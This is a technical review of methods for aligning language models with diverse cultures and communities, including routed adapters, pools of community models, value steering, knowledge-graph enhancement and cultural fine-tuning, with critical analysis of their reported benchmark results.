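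Jo's model represents the United States as a single population. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, extended direct training to subgroups, using 3,362 questions and 70,000 pairs of a subgroup and its answer distribution. Fine-tuning reduced the gap between model and human answers by up to 46% compared with earlier methods, and it also improved predictions for surveys and subgroups absent from training. Neither study used a router or separate experts. Nobody seems to have compared CuMA with a shared model trained on the answer distributions of the same groups. That comparison would be the most useful test of whether the experts improve results.

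### Why lower entropy is not evidence of alignment

Sun and colleagues also argue that CuMA avoids averaging because it has lower entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Entropy was about 1.38 for LoRA and its close variant DoRA, but 1.17 for CuMA. They interpret this as a sign that LoRA and DoRA spread probability across cultures, while CuMA concentrates it on the right one.

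Whether lower entropy is better depends on how much the people in a group agree. If they split 10–40–40–10, their own answers have an entropy of 1.19, and a model that put everything on one option would score 0 and represent them badly. Sun and colleagues don't report the entropy of the human answers, so we can't tell from the figures which model came closer. Jo's temperature result suggests that ordinary chat models put too much probability on too few answers, in which case lower entropy would usually make the match worse.

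In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers and had them answer as people from 14 countries. Every model agreed more with real respondents from those countries, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but the models became too certain, and their answers hardly differed between countries. The paper's measure of diversity, the average difference between countries' answers, was 37.9 for real respondents, between 17.5 and 31.2 for the models before fine-tuning, and below 11 for all of them afterwards. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "Do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8% of real respondents had chosen "Trust somewhat".

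Accurate prediction should produce some of this flattening. Most variation in values lies within countries, so the best single guess for a Nigerian and for a New Zealander will often be the same option, even though two people from those countries often disagree. The trust question is different because the models converged on an answer that was not the most common one. Training for accuracy on individual answers pushes a model towards one best guess for everyone, and training on distributions avoids this.

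### When the same identity arrives in another form

CuMA's router always receives a sentence listing a person's attributes. Real users seldom describe themselves that way, though their name, their writing style, or a mention of a festival or a pension may give clues to those attributes.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the same identities through six kinds of cue: a name or an explicit statement, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and a past conversation written by either a person or a language model. The tasks covered advice, fact-checking and writing about political issues. Responses under different cues correlated strongly, at 0.91 to 0.96, largely because the models answered "yes" to some questions whoever asked. The differences between groups varied much more from cue to cue.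 Out of 24 combinations of task and attribute, names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in 1, real conversations in 9, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20.

On moral judgments and political writing, conversation histories also often shifted the scores for Black and white users in the opposite direction from explicit statements. The models evidently had no single internal representation of "this user is Black" that every cue would activate. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an explicit statement as a request to personalise, even if the user's identity is irrelevant to the question.

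Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, ran a test closer to the survey task. They created 1,000 artificial users, each with a written profile and a matching conversation about careers, and had models answer 18 questions about work values after seeing one or the other. They then compared the distance between the two sets of answers for matched pairs, where the profile and conversation belonged to the same user, with the distance for mismatched pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of CuMA's two base models, the matched distance was 98% of the mismatched distance. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 100%, so the answers based on a user's profile were no closer to those based on the same user's conversation than to those based on another user's. The best model, QwQ-32B, which reasons before it answers, reached 90%. The measure is crude because it counts how often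 a model chose each option number across the whole questionnaire, ignoring which question each answer belonged to.

Neither team tested a demographic router, but their results cast doubt on whether CuMA's router has learned to recognise a culture in any general sense. It has learned which adapters go with certain vectors from one encoder, given one style of sentence. To use it in a chatbot, a developer would have to ask users for their details or infer them, and a wrong guess would select the wrong adapters. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may be missing or inaccurate. A simple first check would be to describe the same person in several ways and count how often the router picks the same experts. PARADE looks up adapters by label, so wording doesn't affect it, but it doesn't work for someone whose attributes are unknown.

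### From survey answers to conversation

Survey training teaches a model to answer as a particular person would. CuMA's prompt begins "You are a person with the following profile", and the correct output is the answer that person chose. An assistant instead has to respond to the person, whose survey answers may not show what they want from it. Someone who says religion is very important in their life may want a chatbot to explain evolution plainly, and someone who distrusts the government may still want accurate information on how to claim a benefit. Surveys also don't measure whether a chatbot's answer was clear, tactful or too long.

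Sun and colleagues therefore trained and tested CuMA on conversations too, with the Community Alignment and PRISM datasets. When the task was to pick which of four responses a user had preferred, CuMA on Qwen3 was right 57.2% of the time, HydraLoRA 52.8% and full fine-tuning 49.5%. (The results for LoRA and DoRA on this task are identical to two decimal places for Llama and Qwen3, which looks like a copying error.)

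A GPT-4o judge used the user's profile to compare each system's written replies with the untrained model's. The win rates below are for Qwen3. DPO trained the models on people's recorded choices, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, trained them on a reward.

| Method | Community Alignment, DPO | Community Alignment, GRPO | PRISM, DPO | PRISM, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | 57.1% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 57.0% |
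| LoRA | 63.2% | 65.5% | 61.5% | 62.2% |
| HydraLoRA | 71.5% | 73.6% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| CuMA | 77.5% | 78.2% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

The prompted model was trained with neither DPO nor GRPO, so its two scores on each dataset differ only because of chance or how the comparison was run. The GRPO scores are partly circular, because the reward came from GPT-4o with the same judging prompt as the test. The DPO scores are better evidence, and they put CuMA 6 points ahead of HydraLoRA on both datasets. But each system was compared with the untrained model, not with the other systems, and GPT-4o judged what would suit a user based on a list of demographic facts. A reply that fits what GPT-4o associates with a 55-year-old Thai Buddhist would win whether or not the actual person liked it. The experts who audited GPT-4o's judgments also worked from cultural profiles.

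## Pools of models trained on different communities

CuMA's adapters sit inside one network, so a developer needs that network's weights to use them. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses several small models, each trained on texts from one community. These models write comments on a question, and a large main model uses the comments in its answer. The models exchange only text, so the main model can be a commercial one whose weights are not public, though one of the method's three modes also needs the main model's answer probabilities.

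### How the community models work

All six community models are versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct fine-tuned with LoRA, each on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or social media. They learn to continue these texts, so their training data contain examples of how a community writes but no comparisons between chatbot answers.

The main model uses the comments differently for each form of pluralism. To cover the range of views (Overton), it receives all six and summarises them in one response. To follow a stated perspective (steerable), it picks the comment that best reflects the requested value or group, and answers on the basis of that comment alone. To match a population (distributional), it answers the question six times, each time after reading a different comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities:

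$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,d_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i=1$$

Here $d_i$ is the main model's distribution over the answers after it reads comment $i$, and $w_i$ is that community's weight. By default, every weight is one sixth.

In one baseline, confusingly named "MoE", the main model reads a short description of each community model and picks one to write the only comment. Unlike a mixture-of-experts layer, this baseline has no trained router and chooses once per question instead of once per token. It is closest to the steerable mode, in which the main model also ends up with a single comment but chooses it after reading all six.

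Feng and colleagues estimate that six community models with 7 billion weights each would add about 10% to the computation of a main model with 405 billion weights. In their experiments with Llama 2 13B, however, the community models together had more than three times as many weights as the main model. A comparison with the main model alone therefore doesn't separate the effect of training on different communities from the effect of the extra weights.

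### The original results

Feng and colleagues measured Overton coverage with Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday situations, each with a list of relevant values. A language model wrote the lists and people reviewed them. For each listed value, a second, smaller model checked whether any sentence in an answer implied it. Feng and colleagues compared distributions using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

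The main gains are a 68.5% average relative increase in coverage, better steering towards values in 26.6% of cases and towards demographic groups in 10.4%, and an improvement of at least 10.9% in matching distributions. Coverage rose from 17.1% to 29.4% with Llama 2 13B, for example, but fell slightly with Llama 2 7B, from 16.8% to 15.0%.

The results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were:

| Test | No treatment | Prompted for pluralism | One community ("MoE") | Modular Pluralism |
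|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton: values covered | 24.7% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 54.9% |
| Steerable: stated value | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| Steerable: demographic group | 53.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| Distributional: distance from national surveys | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

The coverage row comes from a second checking model. The same Modular Pluralism system scored only 29.0% with the first, so coverage figures from different checkers can't be compared. Five annotators also compared 100 pairs of answers and more often chose Modular Pluralism's as the more pluralistic. They judged whether an answer reflected diverse values, not whether they would want it themselves.

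Some of the distributional gain may come from averaging alone, whatever communities the models were trained on. Chat models tend to be overconfident, and the average of several distributions is always at least as spread out as those distributions are on average. If three comments lead the model to answer 90–10 and three lead it to answer 10–90, the average is 50–50. On American survey questions, ChatGPT's entropy rose from 0.40 to 0.71 with the six communities. Spreading out a model's answers can by itself bring them closer to survey answers, as Jo's temperature correction did, but Feng and colleagues did not test such a correction.

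Adding a missing community to the pool gives better evidence that the content of the comments matters. The default pool draws on American news and mainly Western forums, and its improvement on national surveys was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%). Feng and colleagues trained further models on descriptions of cultural norms, one per continent. Adding the Asian model to the pool reduced the distance from Japanese and Indian answers by 5.2% on average, and adding the African model reduced the distance from Nigerian and Kenyan answers by 6.7%. Results for other countries stayed about the same, so the gain can't simply come from averaging over one more model.

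The effect is small, though, and a pool of only the continental models did slightly worse than the political pool on the global survey (0.322 against 0.316 with ChatGPT). This is probably partly because the continental models are weighted equally, whichever country the question is about.

### VITAL's test on health questions

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested the same community models on health questions, such as whether to refuse a vaccine or donate a kidney. They got 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions by filtering existing collections, including Value Kaleidoscope and the surveys Feng and colleagues had used. Their prompting baseline added one sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives.

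The averages below are for the chat versions of seven of the eight main models, leaving out Llama 2 70B, which was given only a fifth of the data.

| Test | No treatment | Prompting | One community ("MoE") | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton: values covered | 26.9% | 31.4% | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| Steerable: stated value | 53.5% | 53.3% | 43.4% | 44.1% |
| Steerable: demographic group | 53.8% | 52.6% | 45.8% | 46.1% |
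| Distributional: moral dilemmas | 0.302 | 0.259 | 0.331 | 0.218 |
| Distributional: opinion polls | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.456 | 0.318 |

Prompting and the "MoE" baseline both covered more values than Modular Pluralism on all eight chat models, although "MoE" uses one comment instead of six. Modular Pluralism and "MoE" both did worse on average at steering than the unmodified model. Modular Pluralism was best on average at matching distributions, but prompting beat it on four of the eight models for moral dilemmas and on two for polls.

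The coverage test favours long answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to imply a listed value. ChatGPT's answers averaged 5.2 sentences with Modular Pluralism and 11.6 with prompting, which probably explains much of the gap in coverage. But length can't explain all of it, since prompting was also the strongest alternative to Modular Pluralism when human annotators and GPT-4 compared pairs of answers.

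The summary seems to lose most of what the communities contribute. Shetty and colleagues found that the six comments together covered 47.8% of the listed values, more than twice the average coverage of the final answers, though the comments are also much longer in total. In the original experiments, only about half of the comments were detectably reflected in the main model's response. Better community models would not help much if the main model leaves out what they write.

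The distributional results also fit the overconfidence explanation. The pretrained versions of the same seven models, without preference training or community models, had average distances of 0.172 on moral dilemmas and 0.263 on polls. Both are lower than the distances Modular Pluralism achieved with the chat versions. The community models may mostly be undoing some of the certainty that chat training adds.

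### Replacing the community models

If one model can imitate many viewpoints, separately trained community models may be unnecessary. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with role-playing in a method called EthosAgents. For each situation, DeepSeek-R1 invents six characters, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stake in the matter. Qwen2.5-7B then writes a comment as each character, and the main model uses the comments in the same three ways as before.

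Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, changed a model's internal activations instead. They started with 31 values, including benevolence, fairness and karma. For each value they collected pairs of texts that describe the same scenario but take opposite stances on the value, and found the direction $v$ in the model's hidden states that separates the two sides. A classifier picks the six values most relevant to a question. For each one, a Llama model writes a comment while the system shifts its hidden states:

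$$\hat h = h+\lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. This is the same operation as adding a person's embedding to a hidden state, except that the vector stands for a value and no person or group supplies it.

Both methods used VITAL and the same seven chat models:

| Test | Prompting | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton: values covered | 31.4% | 20.3% | 29.9% | 37.0% (scored differently) |
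| Steerable: stated value | 53.3% | 44.1% | 45.7% | 55.0% |
| Steerable: demographic group | 52.6% | 46.1% | 49.0% | 53.8% |
| Distributional: moral dilemmas | 0.259 | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Distributional: opinion polls | 0.364 | 0.318 | 0.263 | 0.254 |

Neither paper includes VITAL's prompting baseline. EthosAgents covers far more values than Modular Pluralism, but prompting covers more than EthosAgents on four of the seven models. The instructions for EthosAgents' comments also call for two or three core values and the relevant rights or duties, which is close to what the coverage test measures. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, a single character raised coverage from 32.4% to 38.0%, and all six raised it to 44.3%, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on having several characters.

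Zhong and colleagues say that EthosAgents steers better than earlier methods on almost every model, but in their detailed results the untreated model scores higher in 11 of 14 comparisons. When DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote the comments, average accuracy in steering towards demographic groups rose from 49.0% to 59.0%, above the untreated models' 53.8%. But DeepSeek-V3 is also far more capable, so the gain may not come from the characters.

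VISPA's coverage figure of 37.0% is not comparable with the others. Zheng and colleagues list a different checking model from the one used for the baselines they copied, and changing only the checker nearly doubled Modular Pluralism's score in the original experiments. The 37.0% also matches their average score for how strongly answers imply the values, which they report separately from coverage.

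Another, simpler explanation for VISPA's lead over EthosAgents on stated values is the wording of the prompt. In an experiment with ten fixed values, VISPA averaged 45.6%, about the same as EthosAgents, when the prompt asked for a choice between "support", "oppose" and "either". Rewording the prompt as an open question raised this to 52.9%, with no change to the steering. VISPA's strongest results are distributional, but the untreated pretrained models did better on moral dilemmas (0.172) and nearly as well on polls (0.263).

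Both papers also went back to the original data with Llama 2 13B:

| Test | Modular Pluralism, re-run | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton: values covered | 22.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Steerable: accuracy | 34.5% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| Distributional: distance | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The re-run of Modular Pluralism covered 22.2% of the values, whereas Feng and colleagues reported 29.4% on nearly the same situations. Neither replacement improves much on the original figure.

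Another alternative is to train one model to give several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) rewards a model for the share of reference perspectives its answer matches, with smaller rewards for avoiding repetition and following a set format. Qwen2.5-3B's average coverage score was 27.2 when prompted for several perspectives and 46.7 after training. The trained model beat a modular baseline by 19.1% in relative terms and does not need community models to run. The training and test data come from the same collection, so the model may have partly learned that collection's phrasing of perspectives.

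### Whether a community model represents its community

A model trained on partisan news learns from journalists, and one trained on Reddit learns from the people who post there. Neither group is a sample of the voters or residents the model is supposed to represent. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed pool could reinforce stereotypes.

It is also unclear how much the community models learned. They made one pass through their training texts at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the rate that probably left CuMA's LoRA baseline undertrained. Shetty and colleagues compared the six trained models with an ordinary Mistral-7B prompted to play six health-related roles. Comments from the trained models covered 47.8% of the listed values, compared with 44.2% for the six roles and 49.4% for ten roles. Community training therefore added little to the range of values covered,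 though this test doesn't measure whether either set of comments was faithful to real groups.

Some results suggest that the community models carry relevant information. When Feng and colleagues steered towards American demographic groups, the gain was largest for political party, the attribute the six models represent. The Asian and African models also helped most for their own regions.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested more directly whether models can tell what a community prefers. Lin and Wei used votes on posts and replies from 6,919 Reddit communities to estimate which reply each community liked best. They then gave 17 models a profile of the community and about four replies to choose from. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for communities with few subscribers, which a pluralistic system most needs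 to add.

These models worked only from a summary profile and were not trained on the community. Results improved when Lin and Wei replaced the profile with raw conversations. A model they fine-tuned on community preferences also predicted individuals' survey answers better than prompting did. This supports training on a community's own words, at least where there is enough text. But Reddit votes show which comments people reward in public, and the same people may want something else from a private assistant.

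Invented characters have a different weakness. They all come from the same few models, and Zhang and colleagues found that these models' usual English answers rarely express traditional values. EthosAgents reduces this problem by asking for six contrasting perspectives at once, much as Zhang and colleagues did when they built Community Alignment. But contrasting characters can still give the same answer for different reasons. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a libertarian, a faith leader, a healthcare executive and three others all call infectious disease a "very big problem". Averaging their answers puts nearly all the probability on that response, regardless of how divided the public is.

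### Who chooses the communities and their weights

In all these systems, the researchers or their models determine which views count. Feng and colleagues divided politics into left, centre and right, a scheme that fits the United States better than India or Nigeria, and their cultural pool has one model for all of Asia. EthosAgents uses DeepSeek-R1 to determine who has a stake in each question. VISPA's designers included values from outside Western philosophy, but its classifier rarely ranks them highly. Ubuntu, Confucianism, face, karma, honour and spirituality together came first in about 2% of the Overton situations, while "harmfulness" alone came first in 35%.

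The distributional mode also requires choosing how to weight the models. Suppose the left, centre and right models lead to 80%, 50% and 20% support for a policy. Equal weights give 50% support, while weights matching a population that is 50% left, 30% centre and 20% right give 59%. Feng and colleagues suggest using population shares, such as party registration, but they used equal weights in their experiments. Shares would be hard to calculate for the six default communities, because the same person can read centrist news and post on a left-leaning forum.

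Weighting the community models differently can't correct for a view missing from all of them. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of its parts, so if every model yields at least 60% support for a proposal, no choice of weights can produce 40%. A developer with survey data could fit the weights to it, but could also train a single model on the survey's answer distributions.

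The Overton mode has no explicit weights, so the main model determines how much space each comment gets. Shetty and colleagues found that the order of the comments affects this, and giving them equal space would risk false balance. Feng and colleagues warn that someone could train a community model on hateful forums and add it to the pool.

With separate models, a community could choose its own training texts, inspect its own model, and correct or withdraw it without anyone retraining the main one. These benchmarks don't measure this practical advantage. In the experiments so far, researchers chose the texts.

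## Adding knowledge about people and cultures to a model's representations

In Modular Pluralism, the main model receives knowledge about communities as written comments. A developer can instead build outside knowledge into the model's own vectors and weights, as CuMA does with its profile vector. Rater embeddings learned only from ratings don't count as knowledge-enhanced, though learned vectors for raters' attributes can improve predictions slightly. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), replacing yes-or-no attribute codes with learned embeddings raised the F1 score on hate speech from 0.698 to 0.706 for women and from 0.675 to 0.688 for men.

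Most of the evidence on knowledge enhancement concerns facts. *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (Fichtl, Vladika and Groh, 2024) reviewed 26 studies that added knowledge to language models through adapters. The tasks included answering questions, recognising names, translating, and classifying the relation between two entities, but none involved predicting which of two answers people would prefer.

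### From a fact to a vector

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (Japan, has custom, removing shoes indoors). TransE, a standard method, gives every entity and every relation a vector, and trains the vectors so that true facts satisfy

$$h + r \approx t$$

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with Japan at $(2,1)$ and "has custom" at $(1,3)$. Their sum is $(3,4)$. If "removing shoes indoors" lies at $(3.1, 3.9)$, it is only 0.14 away, so the model scores it as a likely Japanese custom. A custom at $(0,5)$ is 3.2 away, so the model scores it as an unlikely one. Training reduces this distance for facts in the graph and increases it for false statements, which developers create by replacing the head or tail of a fact with a wrong one.

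For cultures, this method tends to push the vectors for all of a country's customs close together. Bowing, for example, is also a Japanese custom, so its vector should lie near $(3,4)$ too. More elaborate methods reduce this problem. A plain triple also doesn't record how many people follow a custom, so it represents a practice followed by 95% of the population the same way as one followed by 55%.

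The language model can't use these vectors directly, because its own have a different length and their numbers mean different things. Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*, bridge the gap with a learned projection:

$$H_e = W X_e + b, \qquad H = [H_q : H_e]$$

Here $X_e$ is the entity's graph vector, $H_e$ is that vector translated into the model's space, and $H_q$ holds the vectors for the question's tokens. The colon means the model receives $H_e$ alongside $H_q$, so a question of 12 tokens becomes 13 vectors. With graph vectors of length 512 and a model of width 4,096, the projection $W$ has about 2.1 million weights. Training first adjusts only the projection, then adjusts the projection and the model's output layer together.

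They compared this with fine-tuning the same models on questions and answers drawn from the same graph. On questions about company ownership, using data from a European central bank, TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, improved from 76.6% exact answers to 90.1%. The graph vectors help most obviously with names that look alike, such as two companies called BetaCorp and Beta Corp Spa. Gains varied widely on Wikidata questions, where Vicuna 13B went from 65.7% to 66.4% and Mistral 7B from 22.1% to 60.5%. But Mistral's baseline was less than half that of the much smaller TinyLlama (53.9%), which suggests the fine-tuning went wrong.

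Every question in these tests has a correct answer and is about an entity identified in advance. A cultural version would need a way to choose which country's vector to use. A survey or graph may also cover only 60 or so countries. If their vectors are linearly independent, which is easy for 60 vectors in 512 dimensions, a linear projection can send each one to any point. The model could then learn a separate code for each country from its training examples without using any information in the graph, so better answers for those countries would not show that the knowledge helped. A developer could check by testing countries absent from training, or by replacing the graph vectors with random ones.

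### Knowledge adapters and soft prompts

An adapter can store the facts in its own weights instead. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Adapters for Enhanced Modeling of Multilingual Knowledge and Text*, inserted small layers into frozen multilingual models. Unlike LoRA, each layer includes a nonlinear step $\sigma$ between its two thin matrices:

$$A(h)=W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}h+b_{\text{down}})+b_{\text{up}}$$

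One adapter, trained on 9.4 million Wikidata triples, learned to represent the text "Zurich, is located in" close to "Switzerland" and far from other entities. Another learned to bring together the names of one entity in different languages, such as Zurich and Zurigo. Two more did the same with whole sentences. Another layer then learned how to weight the four adapters' outputs. The adapters increased the number of weights by about 0.5%, and the enhanced models did better on tasks that need facts, such as classifying relations across languages, and no worse on general language tasks.

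Soft prompts, the trainable vectors that PRISM-X places before a user's text, do not require a graph. Training adjusts them directly to produce the desired outputs, so they contain knowledge about a culture only if the examples or the training objective supply it. Survey results can serve as that objective even when the score is not differentiable and so cannot be used for ordinary gradient training. One earlier method used differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate prompts and keeps the ones that score better.

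| Method | Where the knowledge sits | How a developer changes a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Graph vector and projection | A vector for each entity, added to the input | Update the vector |
| Knowledge adapter | Small layers inside the model | Retrain the adapter |
| Soft prompt | Trainable vectors at the input | Retrain the vectors |
| Retrieved text | A database outside the model | Edit the entry |

Retrieved text is the natural baseline for the other three methods because a pretrained model can already process a sentence like "In Japan, people take off their shoes indoors", but must be trained to use a projected vector.

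### Training on what demographic groups write

In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification*, Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023) tested whether teaching a model how different groups write improves its representations of them. They used Trustpilot customer reviews from five countries in four languages. They continued training mBERT, an older multilingual model, by having it fill in masked words and predict the author's gender or age group. They then fine-tuned it to classify a review's sentiment or topic.

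Their most useful comparison was with a model trained on the same reviews but not on the reviewers' gender or age. The F1 scores below are averaged over the countries and are for the version that predicts the reviewer's group from the masked words.

| Task | Original mBERT | Reviews only | Reviews and author's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, gender data | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Topic, gender data | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
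| Sentiment, age data | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Topic, age data | 58.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Author's gender, sentiment reviews | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.7 |
| Author's age, sentiment reviews | 59.8 | 62.5 | 60.0 |

Training on more reviews accounts for most of the improvement. Adding demographic labels changed the sentiment and topic scores by between −0.1 and 0.6 points. The oddest result is that the model trained to predict authors' ages was then worse at predicting them than the model trained only on the reviews.

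Hung and colleagues also repeated the training with single-language models, since part of mBERT's gain could have come from extra training in each language. After controlling for language and subject matter, they concluded that the gains did not come from demographic knowledge. The experiment covered only age and gender, and the models were far smaller than current assistants. Sentiment and topic may also depend little on who wrote the review. Still, without the reviews-only comparison, the gains would have been credited to demographic representations, so studies of cultural adapters need an equivalent control.

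### Fine-tuning on cultural data

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) argues that later training stages supply too little cultural material for a model to learn from. The team used a language model to tag 5.6 million examples from public datasets, counting an example as cultural if it touched on topics such as customs, values, stereotypes, food or holidays. The share was 65% in a sample of web text used for pretraining, 12% in a dataset of instructions, 18% in one used for preference training, and under 1% in one used to teach reasoning. The 65% is probably high for real pretraining, because the team took 10,000 documents from most languages regardless of how much web text each has. The tags are also rough, since agreement between the tagger and the majority of human annotators on the type of culture ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, depending on the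 language.

They then tried two remedies on Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights. In the first, they fine-tuned the finished model further on the 475,000 examples with a cultural tag. In the second, they fine-tuned the pretrained version on all 3.1 million examples, with the tags written into the text. Each prompt ended with labels such as the type of culture, the place, the subject and the task, and each answer began with them. The team removed many of the labels at random so that the model could also work without them.

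The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each remedy. Fine-tuning on cultural examples is compared with the finished model, and training with the labels is compared with the same training without them.

| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuning on cultural examples | Adding labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Judging behaviour by local norms | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD | Everyday cultural facts | −0.8 | −1.0 |
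| BBQ | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| MGSM | School mathematics | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU | General knowledge | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Fine-tuning on cultural examples barely changed the cultural scores and made the model worse at mathematics. Sahu and colleagues point out that earlier work did better with carefully curated cultural data, so the weak result may come from filtering a general dataset. The finished model may also have already learned what it could from such examples.

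The labels worked better on norms but slightly reduced knowledge of everyday facts. They probably helped the model apply what it already knew, since naming the place and subject before answering narrows down which norms are relevant. The experiment did not test the cultural labels separately from the others, so labels for subject or task could account for part of the gain. The labels are text, which was also an effective way to condition the model in CuMA, where the profile mattered more in the prompt than in the router.

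### A graph of everyday customs

Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, built a knowledge graph of customs in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. GPT-4o wrote if–then statements linking one action to the next, on 65 subjects such as breakfast, weddings and funerals. The researchers built chains of actions by repeatedly asking it what happens between two actions and what comes after. The graph contains 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the languages of the other four countries.

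Two native speakers from each country checked a sample. They judged whether each statement made sense and linked its two actions correctly, whether it was specific to the country, and whether the chains were coherent. The figures are the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Country | Language | Correct | Specific to the country | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | English | 96.6 | 40.0 | 82.9 |
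| China | English | 86.9 | 80.8 | 70.2 |
| | Chinese | 85.2 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
| Egypt | English | 89.2 | 56.9 | 96.1 |
| | Arabic | 82.8 | 13.4 | 89.9 |
| Japan | English | 88.3 | 72.7 | 42.9 |
| | Japanese | 83.4 | 55.9 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia | English | 81.0 | 40.0 | 72.2 |
| | Indonesian | 70.7 | 42.1 | 73.9 |

Most statements were correct, but many would be true almost anywhere. GPT-4o generally did better in English than in the local language, and the gap was widest for Egypt, where only 13% of the Arabic statements were specific to the country. None of the three questions was about how many people follow the custom.

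A search system finds the five statements, or the one chain, in this knowledge graph closest to a question and adds them to the prompt as text. The graph is never turned into vectors inside the answering model. Tonga and colleagues tested this method with 12 models of up to 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. Average accuracy on the Indonesian questions rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points, depending on the language and on whether the prompt contained statements or a chain. On the Arab questions, the change ranged from −1.5 to +0.4 points.

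The results behind these averages vary widely between models. With Arabic statements in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.3% to 59.6% on the Arab questions, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.3% to 37.2%. Several other models scored about a third with or without added statements, the same as guessing among three options. The questions came from 13 Arab countries, but the graph covers only Egypt.

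The effect on stories was clearer. Three models wrote short stories in English set in China, Egypt and Indonesia, and two annotators rated each story from 1 to 10. Adding a chain from the graph raised the rating for cultural relevance in all nine combinations of model and country, by 1.1 points on average. Adding statements from Mango, an earlier collection of cultural facts also extracted from language models, raised it by 0.2. A chain of actions may suit this task better because it gives a story its sequence of events. GPT-4o's ratings of the stories correlated only at about 0.4 with the annotators' ratings on cultural relevance, and at about zero on fluency and coherence.

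Real people made these judgments, but they were rating how well a story reflected a country's traditions. A reader in Cairo could give a wedding story 9 out of 10 for this and still prefer a different story.

### Choosing cultural prompts by vector

Feng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Many Shores*, announce a system that combines soft prompts with routing. It has 20 experts, one for each of 20 countries. The system turns the user's profile and answers to World Values Survey questions into a vector $u$, averages the vectors for the sensitive topics in the question to get $\bar t$, and blends the two:

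$$z=\frac{\lambda_1\bar t+\lambda_2u}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

The router then picks the five experts whose description vectors are closest to $z$. If none is close enough, it groups the experts into clusters and uses the cluster nearest to the user. The chosen experts each write a response, and a final model call combines these responses into one answer.

Survey information affects which experts respond, but the experts' cultural instructions seem to be ordinary text. Although the abstract describes the experts as optimised soft prompts, the method section gives no procedure for training them, and the discussion states that the team designed the cultural agents by prompt engineering. All of the experts run on one model, IBM's Granite 3.3.

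The main result is a rise in "cultural alignment" from 0.208 to 0.820. This score is the share of expert responses whose country is on a list of relevant cultures that the system's own planner draws up, so it measures whether the router and the planner agree. The 100 user profiles were simulated, and no real users judged whether the answers suited them.

The score's standard deviation over 100 questions was 0.386, the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.82, so it must have been 1 on 82 questions and 0 on the other 18. Its correlation with the number of expert responses was 0.99, so it may have recorded little more than whether the system called its experts. The baseline had no cultural experts to call, which put it at a disadvantage. The full system took 45 seconds per question, compared with 6 for the baseline.

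The sample answers cover several cultures instead of adapting to one. When asked whether being a housewife can be fulfilling, the system combined perspectives from the United States, India, Japan, China and the Philippines. This may reasonably present a range of views, but a user in Manila who wanted advice would get about one sentence on the Philippines.

### Customs and preferences

Knowing a culture's customs and matching its members' preferences are different abilities. Someone visiting their future in-laws in Seoul needs to know what gift to bring, and a wrong fact would make the answer worse for almost anyone. But a person planning a wedding may already know the traditional customs and want help explaining to their parents why they won't follow them.

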